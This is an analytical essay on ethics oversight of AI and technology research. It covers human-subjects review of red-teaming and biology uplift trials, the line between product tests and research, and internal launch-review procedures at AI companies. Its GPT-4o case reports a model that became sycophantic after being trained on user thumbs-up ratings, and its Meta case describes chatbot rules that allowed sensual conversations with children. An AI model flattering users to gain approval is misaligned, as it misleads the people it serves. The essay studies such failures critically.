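Reviewers can easily overlook paid red-teaming because the testers look like staff rather than research subjects. But testers may spend days prompting a model to describe violence or abuse. A reviewer should ask about distress, pay and whether testers can refuse a topic, even if an IRB would decide that the data concern only the model.

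A deception trigger can miss the companion chatbot test. If the company's terms mention experiments, the company can argue that it has deceived nobody, although few users will know that their companion's personality changed because they were in a test group. A trigger based on contact with people covers the test whether or not users were deceived. But it also covers the menu wording, so the screening form needs a question about vulnerable users and emotional dependence to distinguish the two.

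### How biology uplift trials have been reviewed

Uplift trials already receive some review. The novices who take part could get hurt or upset, and other people could be harmed if a trial teaches someone to make a weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these trials as an increasingly common source of evidence in deployment decisions.

The largest trial of AI assistance in a physical laboratory had two layers of review. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks of tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and leading AI models with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The others could use only the internet, without AI. Advarra,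 a commercial review board, approved the protocol and every amendment. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorized publication.

The second board did work that IRBs are not supposed to do under the Common Rule, so it is a good model for reviewing research on dangerous capabilities. It is a weaker model of independence, because two funders each had a representative on the board. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study, but an IRB would probably have kept a member with that interest out of the decision.

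A smaller trial at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory, went to the laboratory's human subjects board. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. They recommend tasks that use no hazardous materials and can't produce any if a novice makes a likely mistake. They note that the law may not require review without federal funding, but think researchers should seek it anyway to establish the work's legitimacy.

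Computer-based trials avoid the laboratory hazards but not the other risks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Amazon and a consultancy had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Most participants played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties, and they read a profile of the character's life and radicalization. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had AI help.

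The trial was useful because it found material uplift for radiological attacks. In response, Amazon added training data and updated its content filters before wider deployment, and a retest put the model below the study's thresholds. But an ethics committee should have many questions about a study in which hundreds of people practice planning mass-casualty attacks, starting with who keeps the plans and what happens if a participant shows a worrying level of interest. The main text doesn't name an ethics committee, though one may have been involved.

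The same is true of the main text of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study in which access to AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%. The researchers justify publishing on the grounds that withholding the results would hide a growing risk from the people who could respond to it, and that they left out operational detail. Those are good reasons, but researchers who want to publish are not the best judges of whether they should. The laboratory trial at least put that decision to other people, on an advisory board.

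Reviewers should also ask whether a trial can support the decision that depends on it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the company ran to help judge the risk of releasing its Beam model. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus with help from either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection says the results were not statistically significant and included a large outlier, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. With so few participants, it is safer to treat the results as inconclusive.

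*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these trials because the field lacks common standards. An IRB can already question a trial that is too small, since it may produce too little knowledge to justify its risks. Even a large trial can have too little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did, so the trial could not rule out a substantial effect.

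*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported from the participants' transcripts that the 2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and that newer models were more accurate. A board reviewing a plan to repeat the trial with current models should therefore assume that the novices may succeed.

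## Telling product improvement from research

When a company calls an A/B test product improvement rather than research, it makes the same claim that hospitals have long made about changes to their own services. The best-known dispute over that claim was about a hospital checklist.

### The Michigan checklist

Intensive care patients often have a catheter in a large vein, and bacteria that enter along it can cause a deadly bloodstream infection. In 2004 and 2005, Peter Pronovost, a physician at Johns Hopkins University, worked with Michigan's hospital association to prevent these infections. Hospitals adopted a checklist of five precautions already known to help, such as washing hands, along with training and a system for reporting errors. According to *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement*, 103 intensive care units with 85% of the state's intensive care beds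 completed the program.

Infections fell dramatically. The project had no control group, so it could not prove the program was responsible. However, *Explaining Matching Michigan* cites later controlled studies which suggest the effect was probably real.

The Johns Hopkins IRB had ruled the project exempt under a provision for research on existing records. Someone complained to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the US health department that enforces the Common Rule in research the department funds. In July 2007 OHRP (2007) rejected the exemption because the records did not exist when the researchers applied. Johns Hopkins argued that the hospitals were doing quality improvement. OHRP replied that quality improvement can also be research, and quoted the researchers' documents as evidence. The researchers had written down hypotheses, told the IRB that the project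 would involve human subjects, and called the program a "study intervention" when they published the results.

In a second letter that November, OHRP (2007) noted that Johns Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project and was checking its other quality improvement proposals that sought federal money. Many doctors were appalled. Robert Wachter told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, that it "defies common sense" to require the same patient protections for a checklist as for a potentially toxic drug.

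OHRP (2008) closed the case the following February. By then the Michigan hospitals were using the checklist only for patient care, so they no longer needed approval. OHRP added that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review by one IRB member and a waiver of consent. Its public statement said the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity" (OHRP, 2008). Pronovost's account in Relias Media's *Fallout from controversial OHRP decision regarding IC may confuse PIs, IRBs* supports this: when the team resubmitted the project, "We checked a different box, and it was quickly approved." The dispute over whether the project needed review was a greater burden than the review itself.

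Pronovost then wanted to take the program to other states and asked what the rules would require. OHRP (2008) answered with a test that people still find useful. Hospital leaders should ask whether they are introducing the program for a research purpose, or whether it is "altered or controlled in some way to answer a research question". If not, the program is ordinary care, and the rules can apply only to how researchers collect and analyze data about it. The new hospitals were adopting the checklist because they believed it worked, so the program counted as ordinary care there.

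A patient would have received the same five precautions in either project, but would have been a research subject only in the first, because the hospitals had different reasons for acting.

Current guidance from HHS, the health department, keeps this approach. Introducing an untested treatment partly to gather scientific evidence about it may be research, even if the project is also meant to improve care. Planning to publish doesn't determine whether a project is research, since people also publish accounts of other activities, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish it.

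### Duties that follow risk

Some bioethicists object to the distinction itself. They favor a learning health system, in which hospitals routinely study the care they give and use the results to improve it. *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research* cites two articles, by Kass and colleagues and by Faden and colleagues, for the argument that the line between research and treatment is no longer tenable and that failing to learn from patient care is itself unethical.

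The case for dropping the distinction between product improvement and research is that it puts protection in the wrong places. *Learning health care systems* points out that patients can face risks in a quality improvement project without the safeguards research subjects get, while many studies that add no risk to ordinary care still go through strict review. If review is meant to protect people, its strictness should depend on the risks they face.

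This doesn't have to mean less review. *What makes public health studies ethical?* supports joining research and practice but opposes exempting such work from ethics review. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* proposes screening projects by risk because attempts to define the boundary keep failing.

The argument applies only partly to technology companies. *Accommodating quality and service improvement research within existing ethical principles* summarizes Faden and colleagues' framework, which has seven obligations. These include a duty to keep learning, along with duties to give each patient optimal care, to respect patients' rights and dignity, and to avoid imposing non-clinical risks on them. A chatbot company that adopted the duty to learn without the others would have an ethical reason to experiment on its users but no matching duty to look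 after them. The principle that review should depend on risk is therefore useful for AI, but a designer would have to write the duties to users separately.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

The technology industry's equivalent of the Michigan case is a Facebook experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people online. Adam Kramer of Facebook, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University, published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* calls the experiment "now-infamous".

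The researchers showed one group of users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and another group fewer containing negative words. They hid a similar share of posts at random from control groups. They then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative words. The largest effect was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations.

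Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment. The university said that Facebook had conducted it and that Hancock had seen only the results, not individual users' data, so he was not directly engaged in human research. But the Cornell researchers had helped to design the study. The journal, PNAS, did not retract the paper but published an expression of concern that July. Its editor acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out.

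This was plainly research by the standard OHRP applied in Michigan. The paper stated a hypothesis about human emotion in general, and Facebook controlled what people saw to test it. The authors had told the journal that Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes, so a reviewer can learn little from that phrase. The arrangement also suggests an easy way to avoid review, in which a company handles everything done to the subjects and its academic partners only help plan the study and write it up.

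It is unclear how much harm the experiment did. The tiny average effect is reassuring about most users, but it could hide a larger effect on a few people who were already depressed, and word counts are a poor way to find them. On the other hand, Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, with unknown effects on their mood, and that had caused much less public anger.

### Do people object to the experiment or to what it tests?

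That difference in reaction interested Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the Geisinger health system. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 people in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. One scenario was close to the Michigan project. A hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections either prints safety precautions on doctors' badges, puts them on posters, or randomly assigns patients to the badge or the poster to see which saves more lives. Each participant read about one of these decisions and rated its appropriateness from 1 to 5.

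The badge scored 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment scored 2.74. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern in six of seven non-medical or consumer scenarios, including retirement plans and self-driving cars, though the effects were smaller. In the four studies where they analyzed people's comments, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% made this complaint when the director imposed a single policy on everyone, also without asking for consent.

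Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation, which is that people object to an experiment when they object to either of the policies it tests. Suppose a restaurant randomly serves diners a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the experiment, even if none of them minds experiments. A fair test therefore compares the experiment with the policy each person likes least. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this comparison for seven of the scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the worst policies 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They also thought the hospital scenario was misleading, because only in the experiment does the director know of two life-saving measures and withhold one from each patient.

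To settle the statistical point, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, the experiment still scored lower than people's least favorite policy. In the hospital scenario, the experiment scored 3.33 and the least favorite policy 3.63. About a quarter of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the experiment as the worst option, 37% ranked it as the best.

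Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis (2023) reproduced experiment aversion when they copied an original study, but not consistently in six modified versions, and concluded that it did not generalize. Aarhus BSS presented the finding as good news for policymakers in *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the modified versions changed so many things at once that nobody could tell which one mattered. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2023) reported in *Experiment aversion among clinicians and the public* that clinicians often share the aversion.

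Some people seem to dislike some experiments for reasons other than the policies being compared, and the wording seems to matter a lot. That makes public discomfort an unreliable guide to which product tests need review. Meyer has a stronger point about incentives. If testing two versions brings criticism and committee review, while giving everyone an untested version brings neither, companies have a reason to skip the test. In slides for a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that organizations often have an ethical obligation to experiment to find out what their policies do.

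However, the argument holds only if both versions are acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues contend that the famous scandals involved policies that would have been objectionable even outside an experiment. Their example is OkCupid, a dating site that lied to customers about how well they matched a potential date. If a company should not do something to any of its users, it should not do it to half of them as an experiment.

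### Calo's consumer subject review boards

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had proposed a review process for such experiments before the Facebook paper appeared. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), he imagined a set of broad principles for research on consumers, equivalent to the Belmont Report. Each company that studied consumers on a large scale would form a small internal committee of employees with different kinds of training, such as law and engineering. The committee would fast-track projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and look harder at those that might exploit them. Calo thought this review might give companies public legitimacy and perhaps some protection from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

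This approach avoids the question of whether a test counts as research, because studying consumers for profit is enough to make it subject to review. It also suits companies that run many tests, because most would need only a quick check.

An obvious objection is that the board's members work for the company, and their next promotion may depend on the people whose project they are delaying. If the board's decisions are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it reviews projects carefully or exists only for show. Adding outside members and publishing summaries of decisions would help, but companies would resist revealing unreleased products. A board set up to protect consumers might also ignore bystanders, such as the family of someone who becomes attached to a chatbot.

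Meyer's point about incentives applies here too. If the board reviews tests but not launches, the company can avoid review by releasing a feature to everyone at once. Under a better rule, the board would review a risky feature however the company plans to introduce it, and would count a well-designed test in its favor.

### A warmer chatbot for lonely users

Suppose a company's software analyzes conversations to identify users who seem lonely. The company randomly gives half of them a warmer chatbot for a month, tells nobody, and checks which group uses the product more. This counts as research under some of the available tests but not others.

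*Intent* is the least helpful. The company controls what users receive to answer a question, so the project looks like research by OHRP's 2008 standard. But the company can say its question is which version to ship. OHRP did not require everyone involved to share a research purpose, and under its letter one project leader who answered "yes" was enough. By analogy, a single psychologist who helped lead the test to learn about loneliness could turn it into research, even though users' experience would be the same without that psychologist.

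The Common Rule's own criterion, *generalizability*, points more towards research, but the company could frame its question as being only about version 7 of its product and argue that the answer won't apply to version 8.

*Publication* is easy to check but is a bad trigger for review. HHS already treats it as inconclusive, and a rule that required review only for tests the company meant to publish would reward the company for keeping its results private. Regulators should especially want to see those results if the warm version harmed people.

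*Added risk*, meaning the risk users face beyond that of the normal service, is the clearest criterion here, provided someone chooses the comparison carefully. It includes emotional dependence, less time with other people, and the distress of losing a warm companion when the month ends. Even the unproven link between heavy use and dependence in the MIT and OpenAI trial justifies asking for a review, particularly since the company deliberately selected lonely people.

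But the company decides what "normal service" is. If it makes the chatbot slightly more engaging every month, each test will add very little risk compared with the previous version, and no single test will look risky. A reviewer should also compare the new version with a fixed earlier one, or with not using a companion chatbot at all. The comparison can also favor the company. If it was going to give the warm version to everyone next week, a small test with good measurements and a stopping rule would reduce the total risk.

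HHS lists the conditions for waiving consent: minimal risk, no adverse effect on subjects' rights and welfare, no practicable way to do the research without the waiver, and an explanation afterwards where appropriate. The warmth test would have trouble meeting them. Its risk is not obviously minimal, and the MIT and OpenAI researchers obtained consent for a similar study, so asking is evidently practicable. People who know they are being studied may behave differently, but a company could ask for volunteers without saying which personality they will get. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* takes a similar view of A/B tests on social media. It considers the risk usually minimal, but for sensitive or manipulative tests it favors a platform where researchers can obtain consent or explain the test afterwards.

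### Launches as experiments

A company that releases the warm chatbot to everyone without the test still learns how it affects people, but less reliably. Critics increasingly describe AI deployment in general this way. In *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, published in The New Republic as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, Barnes (2026) wrote that the company had made an effort to ensure its products were safe but that "troubling questions remain".

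Anthropic studies its customers. On its page *Societal Impacts*, the company says it measures how its model Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another. It publishes findings and uses them to improve its products, so the same work can be both research and product improvement. Participation is clearly voluntary in some of this work. In one study, nearly 81,000 users accepted an invitation to describe how they use AI and what they want from it.

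The term "test subjects" doesn't fit most customers of most AI companies, because a proper experiment has a question, a comparison group and a point at which someone will stop it. A product launch may have none of these, so its users can bear the risks of an experiment without anyone learning much.

OpenAI's work on teenagers shows how much the standards for studying a product can differ from those for releasing it. *The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that the company announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, with a study mode, quiet hours and notifications to parents about high-risk conversations. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for independent research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project.

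Applicants who want to study minors must explain their ethics review process, how they will handle parents' consent and the teenagers' own agreement, and what they will do if a participant reveals harm or imminent danger. These requirements are sensible, but a researcher must meet them to interview thirty teenagers about ChatGPT, while US research rules did not require OpenAI to submit ChatGPT itself to an ethics committee.

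Releasing the new version before the research was finished is less damning than it looks. Teenagers were using ChatGPT long before August, and the new version added protections, so waiting could have left them worse off. But OpenAI could have introduced the features in stages and had outside researchers compare teenagers who had them with those who didn't yet. SmarterArticles reports that the company planned to complete most of the rollout in about two weeks, far too short to observe effects on a teenager's development.

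The grants may not fill the gap quickly. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by November 13 and wants an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate. SmarterArticles argues that ethics approval could take half of that time, leaving room for surveys and interviews but not for a study that follows teenagers as they grow up. OpenAI "strongly" encourages grantees to publish but does not require it. Grantees must send the company a final report on every project, so OpenAI will see results that parents and regulators may not.

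## Reviewing research projects and launches inside an AI company

Reviewers who work for an AI company can examine unreleased products, question the engineers who built them, and hold up a launch the same day. Outside committees rarely have that kind of access. But company reviewers, like the members of Calo's proposed boards, may be delaying the people who decide their promotions. Any internal procedure therefore needs a good way to handle a reviewer's objection to something that senior managers want.

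### From intake form to appeal

The company with the warmer chatbot for lonely users could review the idea first. A full procedure would have eight steps, and Microsoft and Facebook have described how they handle some of them.

1. The product team fills in an *intake form* about what users will experience, who those users are, what could go wrong and how anyone would notice. Microsoft Research built a submission system for its own scientists and tailored it to people who do research on the web, as Tsai explained in *Disrupting IRB* (2015).
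2. Someone outside the team does *triage*, which means deciding how much review the project needs. In the Facebook process that Jackman and Kanerva described in *Evolving the IRB* in 2016, a manager who knew the research area read each proposal and either cleared it or sent it to a wider group. Microsoft uses fixed triggers for its products. A system goes to "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights.
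3. *Specialists* study the risks. Facebook's wider group included experts in law and ethics. The warm chatbot would also need a psychologist who understands dependence.
4. The reviewers set *conditions*. After reviewing a product that imitates a person's voice, Microsoft restricted which customers could use it and required the speaker to take part in making the copy. For the warm chatbot, reviewers might exclude minors, require a weekly measure of dependence, and name the level at which the test must stop.
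5. If the team won't accept a condition, the two sides *escalate* the dispute to someone senior to both.
6. A named executive *signs off* and takes responsibility for the remaining risk.
7. The reviewers keep a *record* of the plan, their advice, the decision and the reasons for it, including any advice the executive rejected.
8. Either side can *appeal*. A product team can usually do this informally by complaining to its own boss. A reviewer who thinks the executive was wrong to approve something needs a route too, preferably to the company's board.

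Companies have disclosed more about the first four steps than the last four, and have often been slow to disclose anything. Jackman and Kanerva's paper was the first public description of Facebook's review process, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*.

In its 2024 transparency report on responsible AI, Microsoft at least disclosed that its sensitive uses team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. The count shows that employees use the process, but not how many products the team changed or stopped, which would be much better evidence that the review works.

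The Ada Lovelace Institute found that corporate ethics committees are often better resourced than university ones but more secretive. Many keep their decisions private and make outside experts sign strict non-disclosure agreements, which in extreme cases has made academic partners suspicious. Despite their resources, corporate labs have approved research that the institute considers unethical, including a Microsoft chatbot capable of spreading disinformation and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of Uighurs in China.

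### Reviewing a study and reviewing a launch

A research reviewer asks whether a study treats its participants acceptably, and the job largely ends when the study does. A launch reviewer decides whether a product should reach everyone, including people who would never have volunteered for a study, and there may be no end date. The warm chatbot could pass research review and fail launch review, because a month-long test on consenting adults, with a psychologist watching the results, might be quite safe even if releasing it to millions of lonely people would not be.

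A company therefore needs both reviews, and it needs to carry what it learns from one to the other quickly. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that the first commercial text-to-image products appeared less than a year after the initial research. It recommends that committees review high-risk projects at several stages, such as data collection and publication, rather than once at the start. In a company, the obvious stage to add is when somebody proposes to turn a research prototype into a product.

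Leading AI developers have a more formal sign-off for models that might help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described a group of staff called the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. This group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can reverse their decision. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board before going ahead. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a corporate governance body to accept a written safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability.

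Under all three procedures, the company makes the final decision. The procedures also focus on severe harms, so they were unlikely to stop a chatbot from flattering its users.

### How the flattering GPT-4o passed its review

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had gone through the company's ordinary launch review. OpenAI first ran automated tests of skills such as math and coding. Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether it behaved as it should, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The company also tested whether malicious users could get harmful help and how the model answered questions about subjects like suicide, and it finished with a small A/B test.

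The safety tests could block a launch, but none was designed to detect sycophancy, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for it. The company's published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Researchers at OpenAI were also studying emotional reliance, which the trial with MIT had measured, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process.

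The A/B test was also a poor check on this model. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it then used the same kind of ratings to judge the finished model. A model trained to get good ratings is likely to get them, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was good for people. A more independent check would have measured something the company had not trained the model to improve, such as whether it encouraged users to make rash decisions.

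Another problem was that OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A reviewer who approves changes one at a time can miss this combined effect, so somebody has to review the combined model as if it were new.

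OpenAI later described its decision to trust the numbers over its uneasy testers as "the wrong call". The mistake is partly understandable, because some of the testers were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, and a company that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them, which would have been a minor setback compared with exposing all of ChatGPT's users to the new model and then spending about 24 hours removing it.

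OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behavior, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

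The first promise is the most valuable because it gives a tester's hunch some chance of outweighing favorable metrics. But OpenAI did not say who would make the decision next time, or whether a tester who was overruled could appeal. Using volunteers would help with informed consent, though people who sign up to test a chatbot may not be the ones most at risk from it.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist approved rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows* carried an August 2025 Reuters investigation of the rules, an internal document of more than 200 pages that told staff and contractors what the chatbots could acceptably say. The rules also allowed false medical information and arguments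 that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta confirmed that the document was real. It said the passages about children were errors that contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. But the rules also banned describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so whoever wrote that section had thought about which descriptions to allow. This makes it harder to believe that the writers simply made a drafting mistake, though the senior people who approved the document may not have read all of it closely.

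A list of senior approvers is weak evidence of careful review, especially for a long document. A record of who examined each high-risk section and what they said about it would be more useful. The reported approvers did not include the child safety team, whose members seem to have had strong opinions.

Some of those opinions became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, as Reuters reported in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). In January 2024 Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chatbots that played minors. The company's global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them. In March another employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the managers responsible for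 generative AI had refused, saying the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's.

The state alleged that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected the safety staff's recommendations. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking. The cited documents contain no messages by Zuckerberg, and some support Meta's account that he wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and stop adults from creating romantic chatbots that portray minors. According to a meeting summary, however, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed".

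By April 2026, New Mexico had won a jury trial under consumer protection law, according to Bloomberg Law's *New Mexico AG Slams Meta's Threat to Exit Over Age Verification* (2026). The lawsuit concerned sexual material and propositions reaching children on Facebook and Instagram generally, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the chatbot review.

Even on Meta's version of events, the specialists had identified serious risks before or around the time the chatbots came out in early 2024, so more expertise would not have helped much. The reviewers needed a way to appeal to someone who could overrule the product managers. If the decision really was the chief executive's, only the board could have overruled it. Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions two years later, after the press and Congress got involved.

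### Automating the review

While the chatbot rules were still in force, Meta was changing how it reviewed its other products. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of risk assessments for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. These assessments cover matters like privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false information. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had required Meta to conduct privacy reviews.

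Under the old system, a product team could not release a feature to billions of users until human assessors approved it. Under the new one, the team completes a questionnaire and in most cases gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team then verifies that it has met those requirements. It also decides whether to request a manual review by humans, either because the project involves new risks or because the team wants more feedback.

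Some automation is sensible. A company that constantly updates its products can't convene a committee for every minor change, and a model can apply a checklist more consistently than a tired employee. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that companies will need more AI for review to be both fast and good, though she also wanted human checks on it. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents showed it was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

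I worry more about product teams choosing when to involve a human than about the AI's instant answer, which worries me least of anything in the plan.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch. This gives teams a reason to decide that their projects involve no new risks. Krieger said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

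A better version would let the software clear trivial changes but give somebody outside the product team the power to review any project. That person would also check a random sample of the automated approvals and publish how often a human disagreed with the software. Without that figure, it's hard to judge how well Meta's audits work.

The plan's effects might differ by region. Meta told staff that its European headquarters in Ireland would continue to make decisions about products and data in the European Union, which Allyn and Bond note has stricter rules for online platforms. In October 2025, the company reportedly cut more than 100 jobs in privacy and risk management. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the company explained in an internal memo that automation had reduced the number of roles it needed. Having fewer human reviewers will make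 it harder for Meta to return to human review if the automated system misses problems.

### Outside advisory boards

Outside advisers don't depend on the company for a career, so they can object more freely. Two well-known boards had very different experiences.

Google announced an eight-member council on AI ethics in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. More than 2,000 signed a petition for her removal, and another member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before the members had reviewed anything. The council's role would have been only advisory.

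Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that gave it substantive advice for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project as the resignations became public.

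The Axon board had no veto, but it had studied the technology, recorded a vote and built a reputation that its members could use against the company. Mass resignation can influence a product, but it removes the people who object most strongly from the next decision. A company could get some of the same benefit without losing its board by agreeing in advance to publish the board's advice and to explain in writing whenever it goes against that advice.

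An outside board also can't handle the volume. A group that meets four times a year could not have reviewed the GPT-4o update and everything else OpenAI was releasing. It would do better to set policy, take the few hardest cases and hear appeals from the company's own reviewers.

### Reporting lines, vetoes and audits

Unlike a university ethics board, company reviewers generally can't block a project. At OpenAI, the staff advisory group can recommend against a launch, but the company's leaders decide. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is the check on those leaders, so its independence from them matters a lot.

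That committee originally included Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee decisions by his own management team. Altman left it in September 2024, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024), and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on OpenAI's board, became chair. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That power is much closer to a real veto, although the committee still depends on staff to tell it about problems.

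The reporting line below the board is less clear from outside. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work into other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that the leaders of its research on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). If so, one manager sits between these specialists and the company's leaders. That makes responsibility clear, but it also lets one person stop a warning from going further.

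Internal audit could give the board another source of information. Auditors don't decide whether to launch a model. They check afterwards whether the company followed its own procedure, and they report directly to the board. Banks and publicly listed companies routinely have them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare three things such auditors might examine:

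| What auditors examine | Example | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid | Most direct, but expensive and soon out of date |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring detects misuse in practice | More stable, with moderate cost |
| Governance | Whether anyone can override a safety decision, and how | Cheapest and most stable, but says little about the model itself |

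A governance audit might have found the gap behind the GPT-4o episode, which was that OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it. An auditor can notice a mismatch like that without knowing how to train a model. At Meta, an auditor could have picked a sensitive product, asked whether safety staff had objected, and checked whether anyone had told the board.

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could arrive three releases late. They suggest auditing some things more often than others. They also favor a mixed team, with a senior employee who leads the audit and brings in outside specialists, and tighter limits on who sees the most sensitive information. An entirely in-house team is less likely to leak secrets, but people outside the company have more reason to doubt its independence.

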